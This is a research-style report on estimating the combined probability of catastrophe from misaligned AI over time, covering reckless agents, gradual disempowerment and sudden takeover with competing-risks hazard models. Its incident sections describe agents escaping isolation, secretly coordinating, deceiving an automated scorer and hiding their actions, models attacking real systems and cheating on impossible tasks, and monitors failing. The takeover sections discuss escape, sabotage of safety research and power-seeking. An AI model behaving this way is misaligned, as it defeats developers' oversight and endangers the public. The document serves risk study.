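# Combining several misaligned-AI catastrophe scenarios into one estimate of risk over time

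## What does it mean to put several AI threats on one risk curve?

AI safety researchers have described several ways in which AI systems that pursue the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. Software agents might do enormous damage while carrying out a task. AI might replace people in the economy, culture and government until people no longer have a say. Or AI systems might seize power. A combined risk curve gives, for each future date, the probability that misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe by then in any of these ways. Adding up the separate probabilities is not enough to produce this curve, for reasons familiar to medical statisticians who study causes of death.

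### Terms

An AI system is misaligned if it tends to act against what its developers, its users or society at large intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, uses roughly this definition. A system can be misaligned without malice. In one experiment the review describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Misalignment is different from loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may still control a misaligned system if the safety measures around it are good enough.

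A threat model describes a route by which misaligned AI leads to catastrophe, including what the systems do, what enables them, and why people fail to stop them. Its capability threshold is the level of AI capability at which that route first becomes feasible. Nobody knows this level precisely, so a range usually describes it better than a point. Capability also has no natural unit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses an index that runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outdoes the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Crossing a threshold makes a catastrophe possible, but for one to happen, the systems must also tend to use their abilities harmfully, and someone must have deployed them where they can do harm.

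Once a threat is feasible, danger builds up over time. Its rate at a given moment is the hazard: the chance, per month or per year, that the catastrophe happens now, provided it has not happened already. With a hazard of 1% a month, in an example of Gan's, the probability of catastrophe within a year is about 11%. That is a little under the 12% one gets by multiplying, because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for June to add. (The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested 1% a month as a possible cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may run.)

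A risk curve adds up the hazard over time to show the probability that the catastrophe has happened by each date. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. It is flat until a threat crosses its threshold, climbs steeply while the hazard is high, and levels off if people bring the danger under control. The rise between two dates is the probability that the catastrophe happens between them.

### Three threats

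In the reckless-agent scenario, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a command line) cause a catastrophe by pushing past limits in pursuit of a task or a poorly judged aim, without a sound long-term plan to seize power. According to Futurism, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a model reckless when it seems to ignore safety limits set by common sense or explicit instructions. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could be excellent at a contained job such as hacking but poor at judging whether the job serves any workable plan. It might then take dangerous steps towards a takeover that had no chance of succeeding. The catastrophe is the damage itself, such as mass deaths or the collapse of infrastructure that millions of people depend on, and humanity might recover from it.

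There is a small precedent for such behaviour. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no human directed the individual steps.

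Gradual disempowerment is slower and does not require any AI system to plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their labour. As AI becomes the more competitive choice in one role after another, firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not, and people who have lost economic power find it harder to defend their political power. The catastrophe is that humans permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could plausibly follow.

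In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems seize decisive power over humanity in a short time, possibly after a long period of deception. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, compares two well-known stories of this kind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI manipulates its own training, smuggles out copies of itself and creates a virus, so that humans desperate for a cure give it computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of models helps to build and align the next, until a very misaligned one deliberately makes its successor worse. Barak finds the second story much more realistic, although he thinks the last few years have made it less likely too. In both, the catastrophe is that humans quickly lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives.

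These outcomes differ in severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes a catastrophe as non-existential if people survive, civilization keeps or can rebuild enough of its capacity, and humans retain or can regain meaningful agency. A combined estimate therefore depends on which outcomes it counts. Reckless agents may account for a substantial part of the total if it includes any disaster with mass casualties. An estimate limited to extinction and permanent disempowerment excludes every disaster from which humanity recovers.

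Gradual disempowerment is also hard to place on a risk curve, because the curve requires a date and disempowerment does not happen on any particular day. A natural choice of date is the point of no return, after which humans no longer have a plausible chance of preventing the catastrophe. This point may pass years before the worst effects appear, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

### "If AI reaches level X" and "by 2035"

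Some estimates attach a probability to a level of AI capability and others attach one to a date. They are easy to mix up.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives risk estimates for levels of AI capability rather than for dates. It estimates that AI that makes AI research and development ten times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 5% chance of AI takeover if developers made no special effort against hidden misalignment. The figure is 25% for AI just capable enough to automate that research completely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

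Converting a risk estimate for a given level of AI capability into one for a given date requires a forecast of AI progress. Suppose two people both accept Redwood's 25%, but one expects full automation of AI research by 2028 and the other not before 2050. The first expects years of exposure to such AI before 2035, while the second expects none. Their probabilities of catastrophe by 2035 may therefore be far apart, even though they agree about how dangerous such AI is.

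An arrival date is not quite enough either, because hazard accumulates over time. The total depends on how long the world stays at each capability level and how far safety work has got by then. A forecaster therefore needs a capability path, meaning the course of AI capability over calendar time in one possible future. Since nobody knows which future is coming, the forecaster needs many such paths, with a probability for each. Even a model that already runs in months may not be tied to calendar dates. Gan's model counts time from the day AI fully automates software engineering, so it can't give a probability for 2035 without a date for that day.

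The probability of a catastrophe by a given date is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on both how fast AI progresses and how dangerous it is at each level of capability. Hubinger's 10% is compatible with fast progress and moderate danger, or with slower progress and greater danger at each level. Someone could also halve such a figure after a disappointing year for AI research without changing their mind about alignment.

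### Why separate risks do not simply add

Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely a patient is to die of either heart disease or cancer. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria* reports both risks for people with type 2 diabetes. For patients with albuminuria (protein in the urine, often a sign of kidney damage), a standard method estimated the nine-year risk at 21.8% for cardiovascular death and 10.7% for cancer death, which add up to 32.5%. But a patient who dies of cancer in the third year cannot die of a heart attack in the seventh, and the standard method does not account for this. Allowing for deaths from other causes lowered the estimates to 18.5% and 8.6%, or 27.1% together. The two methods gave similar answers for the first two or three years, then diverged as deaths accumulated.

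*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have read figures like the higher ones as the probability of an event in a hypothetical, ideal world without the other kinds of event. The counterpart for AI is the stand-alone probability, which is the probability that a threat would cause catastrophe by a given date if no other threat existed. The lower figures correspond to the first-cause probability, which is the probability that a threat causes catastrophe by a given date before any other threat does. Statisticians call this cumulative incidence. First-cause probabilities can be added together because only one threat can come first. Adding stand-alone probabilities counts some futures more than once, and the sum can exceed 100% if the inputs are large enough.

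Another complication is that the risks can be correlated to some extent. Among the diabetes patients without albuminuria, the standard method gave a cardiovascular risk of 11.1% and a cancer risk of 8.0%, both lower than in the patients with albuminuria. AI threats are probably correlated too, because fast progress or hard alignment would make several of them worse at once.

The comparison with causes of death fails in other respects. An AI catastrophe might fit two descriptions equally well, whereas doctors can usually settle on one underlying cause of death. Death is also final, but a disaster caused by reckless agents may leave a world that a later AI system could take over.

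### What a total depends on

Anyone who wants a single curve has to settle four questions.

Each threat starts adding risk to the curve once the AI it requires exists. Some threats need only agents like those already in use, so they add risk from now on, while others need AI far beyond human experts. Taylor, for instance, expects misguided grabs for power to become a danger earlier than competent ones.

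A shared cause is a factor that changes the probability of several threats at once. For example, if alignment turns out to be very hard, reckless agents and takeover both become more likely. For given stand-alone probabilities, a shared cause like this makes the total risk smaller than it would be if the threats were independent, because more of the risk falls in futures where another threat would cause a catastrophe anyway.

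Descriptions of AI threats can overlap. Suppose agents cripple a power grid in a clumsy bid for control, and a more capable system then exploits the chaos. One analyst might classify this as reckless agents and another as sudden takeover, so adding the two categories without adjusting for overlap would count it twice. Barak says his own families of bad scenarios are not mutually exclusive. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be through what he calls a "hot mess", with many contributing factors and no single event to blame.

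One catastrophe can change the risk of later ones. Extinction rules out everything after it. A smaller disaster might make a later takeover less likely by frightening governments into restrictions, or more likely by weakening the institutions that would have prevented it. The UN panel notes that stopping the OpenAI agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

### Scope

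This report is about misaligned AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories, and Barak also separates catastrophic misuse from misalignment. A terrorist who uses an obedient AI to make a weapon is a case of misuse. Such cases, and war, are relevant here only where a published estimate combines them with misalignment. Hubinger's figure may be one such estimate, since Franzen describes it as covering extinction from AI in general.

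The boundary between misalignment and misuse is blurry and will probably get blurrier. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something by itself. From then on, the process looks much the same as misalignment.

Gradual disempowerment is another borderline case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if developers aligned each AI system with its designers' intentions. It counts as misalignment only in the wide sense, in which AI acts against what society as a whole wants. Many analysts leave it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its section on loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues both cover only active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. They exclude passive loss of control, in which people delegate more and more decisions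 until oversight is no longer practical. A probability of "loss of control" in that narrower sense covers sudden takeover and perhaps some reckless agents, but gradual disempowerment has to be estimated separately.

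## At what capability level does each threat become possible?

The capability level a threat requires depends on the AI's goal and its environment, so no single score on a capability test marks the point where the threat becomes possible. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that together make loss of control possible. The AI must have a goal that people did not intend, it must be capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings must leave it free to do so. For example, an AI that is harmless in a sealed test environment might be very dangerous if it had the passwords to a power grid.

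Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, divide an AI system's surroundings into its deployment context (what people use it for, and where), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (what people authorise it to do with them). The state of society also matters, particularly how much of it already relies on AI and how well people would respond to an emergency. Reckless agents, gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover require quite different combinations of these conditions.

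### Reckless agents

The reckless-agent scenario requires little strategic skill. The agent has to work for long periods without supervision, be good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, and keep going when it ought to stop. It doesn't need to want power. Two other conditions are harder to meet: the agent has to reach systems that many lives depend on, and people have to be unable to halt or repair the damage in time.

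Several incidents in 2026 involved agents with the necessary skill and persistence. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on it in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their test, but they already had a way of getting those. Some agents risked failing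 their own task to help the others learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised what it was doing, apparently as a small trial.

Anthropic found four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In each exercise, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that everything was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of that model's work with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised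 that its target was real, although reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

In these cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. By contrast, the OpenAI agents had cooperated on a large scale and worked on deceiving their scorer. "Reckless" therefore covers a wide range of behaviour, some of it closer to a takeover attempt than the rest.

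### What the incident record shows

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations of AI agents from January 2025 to September 2026. To compare them, Bouke uses the competing-risks method that medical statisticians apply to causes of death, but measures the hazard per attempt instead of per month. An agent attempts a task repeatedly until one of three things happens or it reaches a limit on attempts. It may complete the task within its permitted scope, stop safely by declaring the task impossible or asking a human for help, or escape its scope, meaning that it produces an effect somewhere it had no permission to act.

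Bouke splits the escape hazard, e, into two factors:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope, given that its run hasn't ended, and b is the probability that the boundary lets that attempt through. Training and clear instructions mostly lower a. Isolation, strict permissions and careful handling of passwords mostly lower b. Halving either one halves the hazard. Bouke warns against using this split to assign blame, because an agent may try more often where the environment offers more openings, and whether an attempt gets through depends partly on what the agent chose to attempt.

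If the hazards are constant, the probability that the agent escapes within K attempts is

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where h is the total probability per attempt that the run ends in any way. In an example of Bouke's, escape and completion each have a 1% chance per attempt and nothing else can end the run. The agent then has a 9.2% chance of escaping within ten attempts. If both chances are 10%, the figure rises to 44.6%. With unlimited attempts it approaches e/h, which is 50% in both cases. But suppose the task has no permitted solution, the agent never gives up and nobody stops it. Escape is then the only possible ending, and with enough attempts it becomes practically certain.

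The OpenAI incident came fairly close to that. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

The main counts from the audit are as follows.

| What Bouke looked for | Count |
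| --- | --- |
| **Incidents (22 in total)** | |
| The environment allowed an out-of-scope effect | 20 |
| An environment meant to be isolated had open internet access | 19 |
| The agent continued instead of stopping | 13 |
| The report says nothing about stopping | 5 |
| The task was impossible within the permitted scope | 6 |
| The report leaves it unclear whether the task was possible | 9 |
| **Evaluations (102 in total)** | |
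| Recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
| Treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Did both | 20 |
| Lumped running out of attempts together with failure | 79 |
| Distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Reported everything needed to estimate all the hazards | 0 |

The count of 20 out of 22 is not strong evidence that boundaries are weak, because people mostly write incident reports after something has got through. The two exceptions were experiments whose designers had confined the effects to a sandbox. The reports also omit the number of attempts that the boundaries blocked, so Bouke does not estimate b from them. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary use, and the rest happened in evaluations, internal tests and training.

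Some of the evaluations do separate how often a model attempts a prohibited action from how often it succeeds. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke re-examined, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation, a model attempted prohibited actions in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. Judged by attempts alone, the second setting would seem slightly more dangerous, although it was much safer in practice.

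Whether a model can stop a task also affects how it behaves. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a configuration error, and tried to give up seven more times. A more capable or better aligned model would have had the same problem.

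The audit's counts cover only the reports from one search, and some of the coding required judgement. When Bouke had the incidents coded a second time, blind, the two codings agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task was feasible. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report gave enough information to tell.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the UN panel's interpretation of the OpenAI incident. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of model alignment, and so sidelined ordinary corporate liability. In Bouke's terms, they emphasize b and the panel mostly emphasizes a. Both could be right about how to prevent the next incident, since reducing either factor helps, but the difference matters more for a forecast. If badly isolated test environments explain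 most of the problem, companies can fix them fairly cheaply, and a reckless-agent catastrophe will require considerably more capable agents. If the agents' persistence explains most of it, better isolation will help only until they find another opening. Anthropic accepts part of each view, believing that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents but that Claude should also behave well when such protections fail.

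### How far these incidents are from catastrophe

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity and how hard they are to reverse. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The 2026 incidents look like deviations. Bouke's list includes intrusions, a deleted database and files posted where they should not have been, but nothing resembling mass casualties.

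Cotra is more alarmed, and felt that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent tampering with a test, to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement about the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the damage they did, and it concerns takeover more than recklessness. The UN panel is more cautious. In its brief, it does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

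AI seems to have passed the threshold for reckless incidents some time ago. The threshold for a reckless catastrophe is much harder to locate, because it depends on what people connect agents to. An agent that can break into a company may also be able to break into something more important, so skill can partly make up for a lack of official access. But the agent would still have to do its damage faster than people could contain it.

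### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment could happen with less capable AI systems than the other threats require, but only if society adopts them widely. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) argues that people influence economies, cultures and states both deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need their participation. In the United States, for example, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if the employer can switch to AI, and people who lose their wages have less to spend.

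Damage in one area can spread to others. A company that profits from replacing workers can use some of the profit to lobby for looser rules and shape public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

For this to happen, AI has to be a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as ordinary work, though no system has to plot against anyone. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at everything else would hardly start the process.

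Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people may stay comfortable or even get richer while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. GDP could look excellent even when relative disempowerment is well advanced, so it is difficult to tell from the usual statistics how close the point of no return is.

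The timing depends on adoption as much as on capability. An AI that could do a judge's work does not reduce the role of human judges as long as the law keeps it out of court. Two countries with access to the same models could therefore be at very different stages. Competition would speed up adoption, and Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems are easy to copy and require no minimum wage or social security contributions.

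Some effects could arrive before the capability does. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and firms will spend less on teaching them. The shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI. To place this threat on a risk curve, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate how quickly institutions will hand work and decisions to AI and how easily they could take them back, as well as how capable AI will be.

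*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route, in contrast to the usual "decisive" hypothesis that AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This requires neither a large shock nor superintelligence. The mechanism resembles the failure of an electrical grid, where one broken component overloads its neighbours, which then overload theirs.

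Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which forgeries have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals attack infrastructure through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The threshold in this story is a level of social fragility, and Kasirzadeh deliberately leaves open how to set it. The story illustrates how a collapse might happen, but not how likely one is. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that societies also repair themselves between shocks. Damage accumulates only if new disruptions arrive faster than people can recover from the old ones, which may or may not happen.

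The two accounts overlap, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over systems that may keep working well, while Kasirzadeh describes the systems breaking down. Much of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario consists of misuse by criminals, terrorists and governments, so only part of it belongs in an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

### Sudden takeover

A takeover generally requires more capable AI than the other two threats. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives three reasons why the risk increases with capability.

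Greenblatt thinks more capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. He expects them to do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read, which makes such misalignment more likely to develop and harder to notice. He also expects more of their ability to come from training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

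People will also give more capable AIs more to do. Today's systems mostly have limited access, and humans check their output where mistakes would be serious. Once AIs can run large projects by themselves, people would lose much of the benefit if they checked everything.

The remaining reason is that more capable AIs are better at acquiring power, which involves tasks of different difficulty. An AI might sabotage safety research while appearing to do its job, or it might escape its developer's control. After escaping, it would still have to out-compete humanity, which is difficult even if a careless developer made the escape easy.

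Greenblatt guesses that the risk is 0.25% for AI that speeds up AI research threefold, 5% for AI that speeds it up tenfold, and 25% for AI that automates it completely. He calls all of these numbers very uncertain. If they are roughly right, there is no sharp threshold. The risk is small but not zero well below full automation, and it rises a hundredfold across this range.

The AI's goals and its abilities may also become dangerous at different times. Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (above 5% probability) well before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. During that period, some systems might be motivated to act against people but have little opportunity to do so. He is less confident in this order if AIs keep reasoning in human-readable text, since misalignment might then become plausible only once capabilities are very high.

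In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith examines the conditions an AI has to meet before it tries to seize power. To meet the conditions on agency, it must make plans, choose between them and stick to its choice, and the plans it considers must include going rogue. To meet those on motivation, it must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to acquire power and then use it. An AI that only cares about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes would gain little from stealing a data centre. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet these conditions, or something close to them, because customers want assistants that can plan and carry out long projects.

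Even then, the AI has to judge that seizing power is its best option. Carlsmith compares its position to that of an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Safety measures can target the AI's equivalent of any of these factors. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that AIs will meet this last condition by default.

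Capability matters largely because it changes the odds of success. If an AI could easily take over in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that did not violate any scruples it had. Even a mild preference for power might then be enough. A weaker AI would need a stronger motive or would have to overestimate its chances. The capability level at which takeover becomes possible therefore depends on what the AI wants and how it views the alternatives.

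Many AI systems together could also achieve what none could achieve alone. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for conditions in which humanity stays in power only because AIs choose not to seize it, because people actively restrict their options, or both. The extreme case is one AI with an overwhelming advantage. But several AIs might also cooperate, including some assigned to watch the others, or many might independently stop obeying humans. Carlsmith thinks people could well avoid creating a single all-powerful AI, but only with help from other powerful AIs, and relying on those creates another vulnerability. By default, Carlsmith expects some form of global vulnerability.

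This is probably the best available definition of the takeover threshold. Once the world enters global vulnerability, the hazard is no longer close to zero, though a takeover is not certain. Safety then depends on the AIs' motives and on the measures that restrain them. Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability", although they also worry about malfunctions unrelated to misaligned goals.

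### Could a less capable AI take over a careless world?

How capable an AI has to be also depends on how competently people respond to it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an online essay (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that most takeover stories assume a fairly competent human defence and so need an extraordinarily clever AI. It suggests that AIs only slightly better than people in the relevant fields might be enough, because the human response could be terrible. For example, a government might order a company to switch off its safety tests to help national industry. People might openly help a misaligned AI because they found it exciting or profitable. Companies might decline to use a safety technique because it raised costs by 2%.

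The evidence consists mainly of embarrassing accidents. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed a training signal, so a model was trained to produce the most explicit text possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email.

These stories show that experts can be careless, but the stakes were low, so they are only weak evidence of how governments would behave after an AI had killed people. One reader of the essay objects that if AI cannot rapidly improve itself, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, so a catastrophe caused by a mediocre AI might wreck the conditions for further progress while leaving many survivors. This is a good objection to the extinction scenario, but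 it is less convincing against mass casualties or a long period of chaos.

The essay claims only that such scenarios are too likely to ignore, not that they are the most likely ones. Another reader suggests that disagreements about alignment are often about whether people will do what they could, because optimists say that people could solve the problem with known methods and pessimists reply that they won't. Similarly, two people could agree on what an AI can do but disagree about whether it is capable enough to take over, because only one of them expects a quick and sensible response.

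### Do the thresholds come in a fixed order?

Taylor is probably right to expect misguided grabs for power before competent ones, because a competent takeover requires nearly everything that a reckless attempt does, plus a plan that works. But this reasoning applies to attempts, not catastrophes. A reckless catastrophe also requires access to something critical, and AIs might acquire strategic skill before anyone gives them such access. The threats therefore may not become possible in the order of reckless agents first, disempowerment next and takeover last.

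AI capability is also very uneven. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran complicated joint projects that outlasted individual agents, yet Cotra found that they were not trying very hard to hide from human investigators. An AI might be superhuman at hacking and still naive about politics, or the other way round. Two systems with the same score on a single capability index could therefore be dangerous in quite different ways.

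Recklessness also doesn't always rise with capability. When Anthropic recreated part of the 2026 incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Better training may have made the newer models less reckless. In OpenAI's evaluation, however, the share of agents using the message board rose from about zero at the lowest reasoning effort settings to about 7% at the highest. More thinking seems to have made those agents more persistent.

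Safeguards can move some thresholds more than others. Isolating agents from the internet helps against recklessness and may delay a takeover, but it won't stop a ministry from handing its decisions to software. Laws that reserve certain jobs for humans would slow disempowerment but do little about hacking. Safeguards can also fail as models change. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the incident as a simulation.

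Disempowerment could come before or after takeover becomes possible. If AI progresses quickly and the rest of the economy changes slowly, a company might have systems capable of taking over while most people's jobs still look much as they do today. The scenario Cotra fears begins this way, with agents secretly establishing themselves inside an AI company, weakening its monitoring and influencing the models it builds next. If progress instead levels off once AI is a cheap and adequate replacement for most workers, institutions might hand more and more control to AI for decades without any system being able to seize power by force.

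The thresholds can also affect one another. If AI systems already run much of the economy and the armed forces, an AI needs less skill to take over, because people have already given it or its allies much of the access it would otherwise have to win. In Cotra's scenario, the agents can seize hard power partly because governments and militaries have come to depend on them. A forecaster should therefore give each threat a range of capability levels, state the assumptions about adoption and safeguards behind each range, and let the order in which the threats become possible vary across possible futures.

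## How does a capability threshold become a probability by a date?

To turn a capability threshold into a probability, a forecaster first uses a forecast of AI progress to estimate when the threat becomes feasible, then adds up the hazard from that date to the deadline. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but the inputs are much harder to agree on. For gradual disempowerment, it isn't even obvious what event the date should refer to.

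### The formula for one threat

Let C(t) be the level of AI capability at time t on one capability path, and let λ(C) be the hazard that one threat poses at capability level C. This hazard is close to zero below the threat's threshold and higher above it. The probability that the threat has caused a catastrophe by date T is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(C(t)) dt)

where the integral runs from today until T.

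Statisticians call the integral the cumulative hazard, H. It is the sum, along the path, of the hazard λ multiplied by the length of each short interval, dt. The world avoids catastrophe in each interval with probability 1 − λdt. It has to get through every interval before T, so we multiply these probabilities together. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches exp(−H), so the probability of catastrophe by T is 1 − exp(−H).

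A cumulative hazard (H) can be larger than 1, so it isn't a probability. The two are nearly equal when small, so an H of 0.1 gives a probability of 9.5%, but an H of 0.5 gives 39% and an H of 1 gives 63%. The higher the probabilities, the larger the difference in hazard that a given difference in probability implies. A forecast of 75% implies almost five times as much cumulative hazard as a forecast of 25%, though the probability is only three times as high.

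The simplest choice for λ(C) is zero until AI reaches the threshold and constant afterwards. For sudden takeover, a hazard that rises gradually with capability is probably more realistic, since Greenblatt's guesses at the risk rise a hundredfold between AI that triples the speed of AI research and AI that automates it. His figures can't go directly into the formula, because each is a total for a level of capability and the formula uses a rate. At the level to which he assigns 25%, the hazard would be about 29% a year if the world spent one year there and about 6% a year if it spent five.

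A forecaster who is uncertain about the path and the threshold can list many combinations of the two, give each a weight, calculate P(T) for each, and take the weighted average. Averaging the dates first and then applying the formula once gives the wrong answer, as the worked example below shows.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

Besides capability, the hazard depends on how fast AI is advancing and how much people have learned about making it safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both in a model of the takeoff period, which runs from an "Automated Coder" (0 on Gan's capability index) to AI better than top experts (1). The paper is mainly about why AI companies race each other, but Gan needs a hazard to work out how much harm the racing does.

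The capability path comes first. Computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed a company spends half of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace, but better AI also helps with the research, making it ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same computing power. Progress therefore accelerates sharply. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, and AI takes about 15 of those to get halfway up Gan's capability index.

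The hazard at each moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

where F is the capability index and dF/dt is the speed at which it is rising. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, which is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It builds up month after month even if capability stands still. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, so it disappears during a pause.

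S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal share of computing power cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Gan sets the scale of the hazard so that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% probability of catastrophe. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, because the chance of getting through safely is exp(−ln 4), or 1/4. State and step hazard each make up half of the cumulative hazard.

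Gan also assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half of the capability index, which at full speed means the last three months. The average hazard is then roughly 2% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month after that. Gan's equations imply a probability of catastrophe of about 4% after six months, 15% after a year, 29% after 15 months and 75% after 18. A forecaster with a deadline three months before the end of the takeoff would therefore report well under half the risk of one with a deadline at the end.

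Suppose companies stop advancing AI capabilities for 12 months at the very beginning of the takeoff but continue their safety research, and computing power also stops growing. The state hazard during the pause adds only about 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, because AI at that stage is not yet very dangerous. The extra safety knowledge reduces the hazard of the remaining takeoff from 1.39 to 0.49. The total cumulative hazard is then 0.51, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

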